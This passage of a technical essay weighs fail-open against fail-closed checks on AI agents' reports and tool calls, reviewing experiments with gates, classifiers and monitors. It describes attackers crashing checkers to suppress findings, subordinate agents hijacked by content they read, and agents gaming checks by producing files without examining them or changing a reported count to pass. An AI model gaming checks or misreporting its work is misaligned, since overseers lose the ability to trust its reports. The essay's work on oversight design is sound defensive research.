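Suppose an agent finds a library that attackers are currently exploiting. If the system withholds an accurate report, the company may remain exposed for days, so let D = 50. A false alarm might waste an engineer's afternoon and delay a release, so keep L = 20. The threshold is then 50/70, or about 71%. A rejected report has only a 27% probability of being bad, so the system should deliver it with a warning that it failed the check.

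| Report | p | D | L | Threshold | Loss if delivered | Loss if withheld | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict, internal tool | 2% | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.40 | 0.98 | Deliver |
| No verdict, payment code | 2% | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.00 | 0.98 | Withhold |
| Rejected, internal tool | 27% | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 5.4 | 0.73 | Withhold |
| Rejected alarm | 27% | 50 | 20 | 71% | 5.4 | 36.6 | Deliver with a warning |

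Alarm reports are also more likely than others to fail range checks, because alarming findings often involve extreme values. The scanning fleet's schema allows at most 500 findings. If an agent correctly found 600 vulnerable dependencies, the check would reject its report, and the orchestrator would have less information about the worst repository in the company than about any other.

NASA's software similarly rejected many satellite measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole from September and October 1983, although the ozone really had fallen as far as they indicated. The software used standard ozone profiles ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units, which measure the total ozone above a place, and flagged values far outside this range because it could not process them reliably.

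Accounts differ on what happened next. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*, the team overlooked the measurements that its software had set aside. But Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who belonged to the NASA group, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the team found the problem within hours and analyzed it within days. It then compared the satellite data with data from a trusted station at the South Pole, whose values were about twice as high. The station's values turned out to be wrong, but correct ones did not arrive until October 1984. Meanwhile, the British Antarctic Survey was preparing the paper that announced the decline in May 1985. The climate-science blog RealClimate, which gives the flag threshold as 180 Dobson units, calls the popular story "mostly true, but not quite".

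Bhartia and McPeters give the more detailed account, though they have a reason to defend their team. If they are right, the range check did limited damage because the software flagged the data instead of deleting it and the staff tracked the number of rejections. A company could do the same by storing every rejected report and investigating when many rejections come from one repository or one rule.

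To treat alarms differently, the checker has to recognize them, which is difficult if a report doesn't parse. Searching the report's raw text for library names from a list of actively exploited flaws would work even on malformed JSON. The search would sometimes match a sentence saying the library is absent, but a person could quickly dismiss those matches.

Attackers can also abuse an exception for alarms. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) warn in *AuthGuard-R* that an attacker can keep a robot stopped by repeatedly giving it false warnings. Their design fails closed for ordinary actions but permits a few preauthorized emergency actions, including a request for human help. For the fleet, this suggests sending a rejected alarm to a person without letting it trigger any automatic change. An attacker could still waste that person's time but could not use a false alarm to take a service offline.

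### When the failure itself is suspicious

The calculation for an unevaluated report used the base rate of 2%. That rate is wrong if bad reports cause checker failures more often than sound ones do.

An attacker might cause such a failure on purpose. Someone who can add files to a repository could choose a filename that crashes the checker when the agent cites it as evidence. If a share a of all checker failures comes from attacks with bad reports, and the rest are unrelated to the report, then

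p = a + 0.02(1 − a)

At L = 20, p exceeds the threshold once a is above about 2.8%, so withholding is the better choice if at least one in 35 failures is an attack. That share also depends on the policy, because attackers have more reason to crash a checker if its failure lets their report through.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that approves agents' requests to change cloud systems. If the program can't reach the service that tracks revoked permissions, it treats the permission as expired and refuses the request. This prevents an attacker from cutting the connection to get an old, compromised certificate accepted.

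In the fleet, however, an attacker may want to suppress an accurate report. If a repository contains a library with a back door, the attacker can keep that finding from the orchestrator by crashing a fail-closed checker. The company can make both attacks less useful by choosing the default according to the report's content. It could withhold unevaluated reports with an empty findings list and deliver those with findings to a person. Crashing the checker then wouldn't get a vulnerable repository marked as clean or hide a finding. A separate, very simple component should make this distinction, since the same filename might otherwise crash it too.

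A checker failure can be evidence that a report is bad even without an attacker, as when long reports full of errors exhaust the checker's memory. In one test, *Bounded Loops* found that in 84 of 233 deliberately altered versions, a gate reached a diagnosis but reported that it was unable to make one. If the fleet's checker has a similar bug, it actually rejected some of the reports recorded as unevaluated, and the probability that those reports are bad is closer to 27% than to 2%. The company can find out by running the repaired checker on the stored reports and comparing the rejection rate with the usual one.

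The 2% base rate for the scanning fleet is an assumption and may be wrong. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* warns that the threshold rule fails when a filter's probabilities come from data with a different share of bad documents. The three studies of agents' reports classed between 15% and 55% as misleading, mostly on harder tasks. At 15%, the threshold rule would withhold unevaluated reports at L = 20.

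It might also withhold most of the accepted ones. If the checker caught only 30% of the bad reports, about 11.5% of those it accepted would still be bad, well above the threshold of 4.8%. Failing closed during a crash would then make little sense if the company kept delivering accepted reports that were nearly as unreliable as the withheld ones. The company would first need a better check, such as one that compares reports with the scanner's log.

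### Irreversible next steps

The threshold rule minimizes the average loss, so following it can mean taking a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose the orchestrator deletes an old copy of a repository once it receives a complete and clean report on the new version. If the report is bad, the company loses code it can't recover. With D = 1 and L = 40, the threshold is 2.4%, and the rule would still call for delivering an unevaluated report.

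*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second condition. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if the probability of a loss above a set size stays below a limit. If the company allows at most a 1% chance of losing code permanently, a report with a 2% chance of being bad fails the second condition, even if its expected loss is acceptable. The limit is a judgment about which losses the company can survive and can't be derived from a formula.

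It is often better to keep the report from triggering the irreversible step directly. The company could deliver the report but require a separate, fail-closed check before the deletion. People who need the unevaluated report could then read it, and a mistake in it could not cause a deletion. The check also has to finish before the deletion starts. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about machines, noting that a correct block is useless if it arrives after the machine has committed to a movement.

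### A person or a program as reader

A program usually acts on whatever fields it receives. If nobody has written code to handle unevaluated reports, the orchestrator will treat them like accepted ones, so L stays at its full value. The orchestrator can also leave a repository marked as "not yet scanned" and schedule another scan, which keeps D low. Both conditions favor withholding unevaluated reports from programs, especially if the next step is automatic.

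A person can read a warning and look at the code before acting. If a security team member catches half of the bad reports this way, the effective L falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1%, which favors delivery. This works only as long as the person has time to read the warnings.

By the same calculation, the team should have a person check rejected alarms first. A perfect check would avoid the loss that remains after the better of the two decisions. It would reduce the loss by at most 5.4 for a rejected alarm, 0.73 for an ordinary rejected report, and 0.40 for an unevaluated report on an internal tool.

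Sending a report to a person is not always safe, either. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* notes that for robots, stopping, switching to a backup and calling a human each work only under certain conditions. Similarly, a report sent to an empty office on Friday evening is in effect withheld until Monday.

### Losses that nobody can estimate

Companies rarely know L and D, but they can calculate the ratio at which the decision changes and judge whether theirs is higher or lower. That ratio is 49 for an unevaluated report in the fleet and 2.7 for a rejected one. Most teams could probably agree that a bad scan report is more than three times as harmful as a delayed one, even if they would never agree on a precise number.

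Small errors in estimating L also cost little near the threshold. Suppose the company delivers unevaluated reports because it believes L is 40, but the true value is 60. Each delivery costs 1.20 on average, while withholding would have cost 0.98, so the mistake costs 0.22 per report. In a related result, *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost of misjudging a probability rises as the estimate moves further from the truth in either direction.

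This reassurance does not apply when L could be enormous. If L might be 20 or 10,000, its average depends almost entirely on how likely the large value is, and the company may have no data on that. Withholding is then easier to defend, provided that D is small and someone will notice the missing report. When both losses could be very large, as with an unverified warning about an attack in progress, neither default is adequate, and the company should get the report to a person who can check it immediately.

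## What happened when gates were switched on

The fleet calculations assumed a checker that catches 90% of bad reports and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. In 2026, several researchers measured what happens when agents work under real gates, which are checkers that can stop the work. Only one of these experiments, Elina's test of Maat, placed its gates at the handoffs where agents pass reports to each other. The gates in the others checked tool calls, files on disk or answers to questions, so their results apply only partly to reports.

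### Maat in six simulated workflows

Elina ran 522 trials in six workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. The agents turned sales leads into invoices, triaged hospital patients, released software, mapped a company's processes, ran online shops for two clients, or decided health insurance claims. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the checking nor the scoring used a language model.

Each workflow ran in three modes. With Maat off, nothing checked the handoffs. In "warn" mode, Maat logged its findings and let the work continue. In "intervene" mode, a serious finding stopped the workflow or redirected it. The published comparison covers only "off" and "intervene", with 174 trials each.

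The planted defects were errors in data that the agents trusted. Elina did not tell an agent to be careless, because capable models often resist such instructions. In one insurance trial, an agent passed on a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed only €810. Maat stopped the workflow before the payment agent received the figure. A program scored each run from 0 to 7.

The first version of the paper reported higher scores with Maat in all six workflows. Elina later found a scoring error, read all 94 halts by hand and published a corrected version in September 2026.

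| What the halt stopped | Halts |
|---|---|
| The planted defect | 45 |
| A real defect that nobody had planted | 13 |
| A case that the agent rightly passed on because it could not determine a payout | 1 |
| Correct work | 35 |

The 13 unplanned catches included deal totals that did not match their line items and a payout to a provider outside the insurer's network. Such rules evidently catch some errors their author did not anticipate. But 37% of the halts were false alarms. They accounted for 17 of 22 halts in the hospital workflow, 1 of 18 in the online shops and none of the 5 in the mapping of company processes.

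Two faults together caused 22 of the 35. The first was in Maat's circuit breaker, which cuts off an agent after repeated failures. The breaker's record carried over from one trial to the next, and this pushed Maat to its strictest level of checking. At that level, every handoff had to state where its data came from. The second fault was that Maat checked for this information only at the top level of the handoff. The agents had put it next to individual fields and items, so Maat rejected sound handoffs.

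In a separate test of the breaker alone, it never tripped on a healthy workflow and always tripped on a chronically failing agent, so the test did not reveal the problem. A deterministic checker gives the same report the same verdict only if its stored state is also the same. In this case, the verdict on a patient's record could depend on what had happened in earlier trials.

The other 13 false alarms had simpler causes:

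- Eight times, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing content.
- Four times, it compared a correct denial of a claim, with a payout of €0, with the amount due on a valid claim.
- Once, it read the number of transactions per country as a tax rate.

The 35 false alarms ended 20% of the 174 runs. A fairly low error rate per handoff can produce that figure. The runs averaged about 11 agents, and if a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound handoffs, it stops a chain of 11 handoffs by mistake in 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%, of runs. Small errors by agents add up along a chain in the same way.

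### How false alarms became successes

The first version stated that a halt earned credit only if Maat had found the planted defect. But in the invoice, hospital and software workflows, the scoring programs gave full marks for any halt before the final output, so a gate that stopped every run at the first handoff would have scored perfectly. In the insurance and shop workflows, they counted any blocking finding as a catch.

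The corrected version gives two results for each workflow. The first includes only pairs of runs in which the gated run finished or stopped on a verified defect. The second includes every run and gives no credit for a stop that the scoring program could not link to a verified defect.

| Workflow | Change in score, version 1 | Change, verified halts only | Pairs kept | Change, other halts count as failures |
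|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | +26.5% | +29.1% | 17 of 25 | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | +12.4% | +11.1% | 9 of 25 | −60.8% |
| Software release | +3.8% | +0.8% | 19 of 25 | −23.1% |
| Company processes | +7.7% | +7.7% | 30 of 30 | +7.7% |
| Online shops | +10.7% | +10.6% | 44 of 45 | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | +2.9% | +19.1% | 16 of 24 | −21.1% |

The last column covers 39 halts rather than the 35 false alarms because the program and the hand review classified a few halts differently. By this measure, the gated runs did worse than the ungated ones in four of six workflows.

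Neither correction gives a fair estimate of what a company would experience. The "verified halts only" column leaves out most of the runs in which the gate went wrong. The last column includes them, but its result depends on how the rubric weighs a lost run against a wrong one. Without gates, an insurance run scored 5.92 out of 7 on average, so it lost about one point to errors, while a run halted without a verified defect loses all seven. This scoring counts a wrongly stopped workflow as several times worse than the average ungated run. If a wrong payout did 20 times as much harm as a delayed one, as in the fleet example, the gates could look worthwhile even with the same 94 halts.

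Even under the corrected rubric, a run that stopped on a real defect gets full marks although nobody received an invoice or a decision, so a higher score means less wrong output but not necessarily more completed work. Version 1 reported that gates reduced the cost of model calls in the hospital workflow by 49%, but much of this saving came from stopping correct work. Among the pairs kept, the reduction was 21%.

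The results come from one model and simulated companies, and the hospital gain is based on nine pairs. In the invoice workflow, Maat applied one customer's contract to all five customers, so some of its checks made sense for only that customer. Elina has fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet done a new live run. The engine is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the result files but cannot reproduce every verdict. Because Elina's company develops Maat, the detailed account of Maat's failures is more credible than the original gains were.

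### Gates on an airline's booking tools

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on simulated airline bookings, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. Before a call runs, a gate checks it against the database and either allows it or rejects it with a reason. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, attempted each of 50 tasks five times without gates and five times with four gates.

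The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With 15 fresh runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in a few runs. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other tasks was small enough to be chance.

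The researchers then compared each rejected call with a reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not include the call. This audit included a fifth gate that they had tried but left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
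| Baggage rules | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole improvement to the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Removing that gate lowered success by 2 points, whereas the four gates together had raised it by 12.4. Removing the passenger gate, which was never wrong, raised success by 4 points. Differences this small may be noise. They may also arise because a correct rejection helps only if the agent finds another way to finish.

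Switching on a gate often doesn't make the agent succeed. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. But in another, where a customer lied to get a cancellation, runs with the gate succeeded 16 times out of 16, against at most 1 in 16 without it. The gate checked the booking record and did not use the customer's story.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. Nobody has repeated that experiment, though, and three tasks in which gates rejected calls went worse. In a simulated shop whose tools enforce their own rules, gates did not help. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls that the shop's tools would have accepted, though the difference could be chance. A format checker in the fleet would likewise add little if the orchestrator already refused malformed reports.

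The experiment compared these fail-open gates with no gates, so it doesn't show whether failing open was the better choice.

### Files on disk instead of the agent's word

In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built gates to guard against skipped steps and fabricated results. Their program divides a long task into stages and gives the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. At the end of a stage, the gate checks the files on disk rather than relying on the agent's account of its progress. If something is missing, the agent repeats the stage with a list of the missing items. After a set number of retries, the whole task stops.

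The researchers compared four setups on one security audit. To find a hidden flaw in a login system, the agent had to extract program files, convert them back into readable code, examine them and follow the login logic to its end.

| Setup | Readable files produced | Files examined | Time | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | 34.7 min | no |
| Workflow graph without gates | 0 | 0 | 55.1 min | no |
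| Workflow graph with gates that rely on the agent's account within each stage | 25,232 | 19 | 79.8 min | no |
| StateGate | 178 | 178 | 66.5 min | yes |

In the third setup, the agent met a requirement without doing the work it was meant to ensure. The agent produced more than 25,000 files but examined fewer than one in a thousand. With the single long prompt, the agent examined all its files, but there were only six.

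The comparison covers one task, with one set of figures per setup. StateGate also changed the prompts and restricted the tools, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement. The comparison measured how far each agent got, but not how often a gate rejected sound work.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that compliance with gated rules doesn't depend on prompt length. Their formula for the chance of full compliance is again the one for a chain of m steps, (1 − δ)^m, where δ is the probability that the gate misjudges a step. It equals 1 only if the gate never errs. Their software includes a test that damages simulated files and checks whether each gate rejects them. The test can detect gates that accept everything, but not gates that reject valid files. To detect those, developers would also have to test the gates on unusual files with nothing wrong in them.

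### Answers that pass every gate

In *VReAct*, a pilot study of 47 runs, Afoud and Wu (2026) tried to separate the effect of simple gates from the effect of having a language model judge the result. Their agent, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answered five questions that each required four linked facts from a set of paragraphs. The gates were short programs that rejected empty answers, answers of the wrong type and tool errors. In one setup, a second call to the same model judged whatever passed the gates.

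| Setup | Runs | Correct | Declined or never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Planner, no gates | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Gates and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Gates, planner and judge | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The gates may not explain the difference between 0 and 8, because the setups with gates also contained a rule against repeating the same action. The agents without gates failed mainly because they kept calling one tool until they hit a limit. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that the rule alone might have prevented those failures. In the gates-only setup, the second run of each question also reproduced the first exactly, so 8 of 10 amounts to four of five questions.

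In nine cases, an agent gave a different answer after a rejection, and the new answer passed. The gates prompted eight of these corrections without extra model calls, and the judge prompted the other. The judge caught an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, which all seven answer gates had let through. Adding a gate for this error took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and adding gates for the errors it repeatedly catches.

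Afoud and Wu designed the study to measure silent errors, which are wrong answers with no sign of trouble. None occurred in any setup because the small model never got far enough to give a confident wrong answer, so the pilot does not show whether gates prevent them. Silent errors did appear in informal runs with two larger models, where the judge repeatedly rejected some that every gate let through. Some of these relied on evidence about the wrong person, and in others the agent had inferred a plausible name rather than found it. Afoud and Wu give no counts for these runs.

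One failed run shows why gates miss this kind of error. The question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly identified Esparza's birthplace as Guadalajara, but then chose the wrong Italian and arrived at James Cook. Each intermediate answer had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph, so each passed. The agent that misreads release 2.1 as 2.4 makes the same kind of mistake. Afoud and Wu have proposed, but not yet built, a gate between steps that would have detected that one step returned a person where the next expected a region.

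### One denial and the failures after it

A gate that rejects one step can ruin every later step that depends on it. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) observed this on a large scale in *LEANGUARD*. Their gate checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It is fail-closed, so a call goes through only if every applicable rule can be evaluated without error. In one set of experiments, attackers tried to misuse agents that were allowed to read data but not change it.

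In the medical tasks, the gate denied the call that registers a patient, and later calls failed because the patient did not exist. Success on harmless medical tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. The gate stopped 36,511 calls in these tasks, but many failed only because of the missing registration, so the count overstates the number of separate problems. If the fleet's checker withheld the report that adds a new repository to the orchestrator's list, every later scan of that repository might fail in the same way. An engineer should look at the first rejection in such a series before counting the rest.

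The success rate of direct attacks in the medical tasks also fell, from 53.8% to 14.2%. Protection does not always reduce success on harmless tasks so much. Few of the harmless telecom tasks required any changes to data, and success on them stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

It would be a mistake to blame these losses on the fail-closed default. Across all domains, agents solved 1,918 harmless tasks without the gate but failed them with it. The researchers traced each failure to the gate's first intervention:

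| First intervention | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Denied the registration of a patient | 992 |
| Denied another change that nobody had authorized | 810 |
| Could not evaluate the call and therefore stopped it | 103 |
| None | 13 |

The gate reached a verdict in 94% of these cases, and each time it was a rejection. Switching to fail-open could have saved at most about 5% of the lost tasks, far fewer than wider permissions would have saved.

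Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on the same benchmark family that Reddy and colleagues used for their airline tasks, but it did not raise the success rate. The rate was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with a bare denial and 70.9% when the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Different models and rules may explain part of the contrast. Another likely reason is that agents rarely made forbidden changes even without the gate. They did so in only 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%, whereas Reddy and colleagues' airline gates rejected calls in a third of all runs with GPT-4o mini.

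### How often the gates were wrong

Three of the experiments allow an estimate of how many rejections were mistaken.

| Experiment | What the gates checked | Rejections | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elina | Handoffs between agents | 94 | 35 (37%) |
| Reddy and colleagues | Tool calls, five gates | 320 | 63 (20%) |
| Sankar and colleagues | Tool calls on the customer-service benchmark | 1,702 | at least 72 (4%) |

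The gate stopped 72 calls without finding anything wrong with them, because of a fault in how the software handled the precision of prices. Another 164 calls broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. These 236 rejections, about 14% of the total, were unnecessary by the benchmark's standard.

These percentages are shares of all rejections, so they depend on how many reports or calls were bad. In the fleet example, where few reports were bad, 73% of the rejections were mistaken. Elina planted defects, so in a company where defects are rarer, the same gates would probably have a share of false alarms well above 37%.

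An average also hides large differences between rules, such as those between the airline's cancellation and baggage gates. A company that tracks only the overall figure would keep both gates. Companies should review a sample of each rule's rejections and switch the rule to warnings if most of them are wrong.

### What carries over to reports

The airline gates raised the success rate because the agent could try something else after a blocked call. A gate on reports acts after the work is done, so it cannot produce the same gain. At best, it stops the next agent from building on an error, as Maat did with the inflated payout. Gates on tool calls also do little to stop harmful text. In experiments by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that needed only a false or manipulative reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

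The ways gates fail carry over better from calls to reports, because they don't depend on which of the two a rule examines. Faulty gates reject legitimate empty values, apply one customer's rules to another, or reject a corrected second attempt.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) also provides a little direct evidence for count rules. It studied six weeks of agents editing the author's own collection of documents and scripts. One check compared the counts stated in the documents with the files on disk. When he replayed an old task without the check, the agent left outdated counts in all three runs. With the check, the agent received the correct number after its first attempt and fixed every count in both runs it completed. Five runs are very few, but the check is almost the same as comparing files_scanned with a log.

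### Which premises survive

The case for fail-closed depends on someone soon noticing a mistaken refusal and repairing it. The experiments weaken this premise more than any other. Maat's false alarms appeared in a published table as successes until its author read every halt. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection, a safety check blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm returned weeks later. Both systems had an attentive owner who was studying them, and a company with 2,000 reports a day will probably miss more of these errors.

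The premise that designers overlook cases holds up well, but it is a weaker argument for failing closed than it first appears. In Maat, the checker wrongly rejected the overlooked cases rather than crashing on them, so a fail-open default would have released none of the 35 sound handoffs. Together with the 94% in the experiments by Sankar and colleagues, this suggests that a company can lose much more work through badly written rules than through its choice of default, so it should test the rules first.

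The airline's permissive tools and the missed login flaw show that unnoticed bad results are a real danger. Refusal is safe only in a narrow sense. Refusing to register patients protected the records from some attacks but made the medical agents useless.

The experiments support the case for fail-open by confirming that checkers have bugs, and more of them than a cautious designer might expect. They provide little evidence about whether most reports are sound in ordinary use, because the researchers planted defects, chose difficult tasks or brought in attackers. The researchers also did not measure the harm from withholding an accurate warning, or how often someone corrects a bad report after delivery. The fleet calculation depends on all three.

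None of these experiments compared fail-open and fail-closed defaults for reports when the checker breaks. A company could do so with its own fleet by stopping the checker at random times, delivering the unchecked reports in half of the outages and withholding them in the other half, then comparing the resulting errors and delays. The test would carry little risk if it used repositories where errors do little harm and the repaired checker examined the stored reports afterwards.

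## Outcomes between blocking and passing

Each of Maat's 35 false alarms ended a run. A system can instead reject a report without ending the run, or deliver a doubtful report while limiting what the reader does with it. For the scanning fleet, there are five outcomes between discarding a report and passing it on as normal.

| Outcome | What the system does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver with a warning | Gives the reader the report and the result of the check | Withholding would do more harm than a bad report |
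| Return to the author | Tells the agent what failed and accepts a new version | The agent is still running and can fix the fault |
| Deliver the valid fields | Passes on what the fault doesn't affect and marks the gaps | The remaining fields make sense without the others |
| Quarantine with a notice | Stores the report and tells the reader that it exists and why it is in storage | The report may be useful, but the reader can wait |
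| Escalate | Asks a named person to decide by a deadline | The automatic steps have failed, or both delivery and withholding could do serious harm |

A company can also combine these outcomes. For example, it can quarantine a report, deliver its findings and, if nothing has happened after four hours, ask a person.

### How Claude Code checks both ends of a handoff

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on subordinate agents, both made by the classifier that reviews tool calls. The classifier can deny a task when the orchestrator delegates it. When the subordinate agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of that agent's actions. If it flags something, Claude Code still delivers the results to the orchestrator, with a security warning in front of them.

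The check at delegation can prevent an action. It is also the best time to ask whether the user wanted the task, because once the subordinate agent has started, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message and any task looks authorized. The check at return exists because the agent may have been hijacked by something it read during the task. If the results were discarded then, the orchestrator would lose useful work and information about what went wrong.

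The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that persuasive prose can't lead to a bad decision. The return check therefore evaluates what the agent did, not whether its report is true. An agent that scanned 397 files but reports 412 has done nothing dangerous, so its report would probably arrive without a warning.

When the classifier denies an ordinary tool call, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way to continue, which makes mistaken denials tolerable. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, an agent making 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one, so ending the session at the first denial would cut short many long tasks.

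Claude Code does set a limit. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the model and asks the human. In an unattended run there is no one to ask, so it ends the process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives the same two numbers and says that Claude Code then falls back to manual approvals. It doesn't mention unattended runs, so the engineering post is the only source for that rule.

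The fleet's scanners run unattended, so the rule would apply to them. If 0.4% of harmless calls are mistakenly denied, an agent would receive 20 mistaken denials in about 5,000 harmless calls. A single scan needs far fewer calls, but an orchestrator that runs for days might make that many. An agent whose process has ended sends no report, so the surrounding software has to record that the report is missing.

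### Do readers act on warnings?

A warning in a log helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. In the online-shop workflow, an agent repeatedly counted revenue twice. According to Elina, Maat detected the error but only logged a warning, so the workflow continued. The rule now blocks instead of warning. Elina still recommends starting with warnings when a contract is new, because the company can see what the rules would have blocked. This is a good way to test rules.

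Warnings that reach the next agent are not very effective either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 14 models summarized documents with the help of a subordinate agent, which returned five sentences on each document. The researchers replaced one main claim in the subordinate agent's sentences with a false one, and the models repeated it in 40.1% of cases on average. The rate was 94.7% when the models answered questions about a long document from a subordinate agent's report.

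The researchers tested warning labels only on web searches. Six models received false search results labeled "Low" for reliability and were told to take the label into account. The models adopted 70.3% of the false answers, compared with 75.4% without a label. When false answers came from subordinate agents' summaries, an instruction to verify conflicting results through further tool calls lowered the adoption rate from 39.0% to 35.2% without reducing accuracy on correct summaries.

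The models often detected that something was wrong. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of the runs in which they then reported a false calculation. Yet across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. An orchestrator may therefore read a warning, treat it as important in its reasoning and still leave it out of the weekly overview.

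A warning that identifies the problem, such as "Log shows 397 of 412 files", might work better than a label that says only "Low", because the orchestrator can do something about 15 missing files. Yang, Song and colleagues did not test such warnings.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) followed a warning through several handoffs. Eleven models had to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, based on a note that called the action authorized. Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the actions when the claim was unmarked and 5% when it was preceded by "(UNVERIFIED)". Only five of the eleven models responded clearly to the mark, and Mistral-7B approved every action with or without it. The mark also made some models less likely to approve harmless requests. Llama's approval of those fell from 70% to 40%, so part of the mark's apparent benefit was general caution.

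When models compressed the note for storage in an agent's memory, they lost the meaning of the mark in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions with the mark intact, but between 57% and 81% after a summary and a memory step. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data. The fleet should therefore record the result of the check in its own field, which only the checker can write, instead of in a sentence in the summary.

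Even a blunt warning doesn't fully remove the influence of untrusted text. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models questions along with a suggested answer from a supposed web page, attributed to either a professor or the writer's dog. An explicit instruction not to rely on the untrusted text weakened the effect of the suggestion, but both models still leaned toward it, including when it was attributed to the dog.

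People may be no better than a classifier at stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers who are may be more careful. Still, the result casts doubt on auto mode's practice of handing decisions to people after repeated denials. People may pay more attention when they know that the classifier has just refused three actions in a row, but the study did not test this.

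People may read requests more closely when they are rarer and more substantial. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, although plans may simply need changes more often.

In the threshold calculation, a reader who catches half of the bad reports raised the threshold for withholding from 4.8% to 9.1%. The "Low" label reduced adoption by about 7%, and if a warning prevented only that share of the harm, the threshold would be 5.1%. With the testers' 13.6%, it would be 5.5%. These figures come from other tasks and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a warning rarely justifies delivering a report that the company would otherwise withhold. A rejected alarm is different, because delivering it would be the better choice even without a warning.

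The company can make a warning more effective by having a program enforce it. The orchestrator's code can refuse to mark a repository as clean unless the check returns "accept", regardless of how the orchestrator's model interprets the report. A report that received a warning could still mislead a reader, but it could no longer cause the repository to be marked as clean.

### Returning a report with reasons

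An agent that forgot the commit can usually supply it in seconds on a retry. The Agent SDK allows retries, up to a limit, when an output doesn't match the schema. After that, according to Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents*, the SDK returns the error error_max_structured_output_retries instead of data. Anthropic suggests that developers then try a simpler prompt or fall back to unstructured text. In the fleet, the orchestrator expects nine fields, so quarantine is a safer fallback than unstructured text.

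*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer sequence on tool calls. Three guardrails check whether each proposed call's arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call is redundant. They can pass the call or return it with feedback, after which the agent has up to two retries. If the fault remains, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a human, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

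Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it succeeded in 30 of those 151, but the guardrails wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 runs that had been sound. The guardrails raised its score by 5.7 points, while general safety instructions in the system prompt raised it by 0.4. Feedback on a specific mistake seems to help more than advice given in advance.

However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the guardrails, helped create the scenarios and judged the results, so errors it tends to overlook could have gone unnoticed at every stage. Four in five of the original failures remained. Also, unlike correcting a tool call, correcting a report may change only what the agent says and leave its actions the same.

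The main objection to returning reports is that an agent that learns exactly which test it failed may edit the report to pass that test while leaving the claim false. Suppose an agent reports a complete scan but lists only 397 of 412 files as scanned, and the checker returns the report with a note that a complete scan can't have missing files. The agent can scan the other 15 files, but it can also just change the number.

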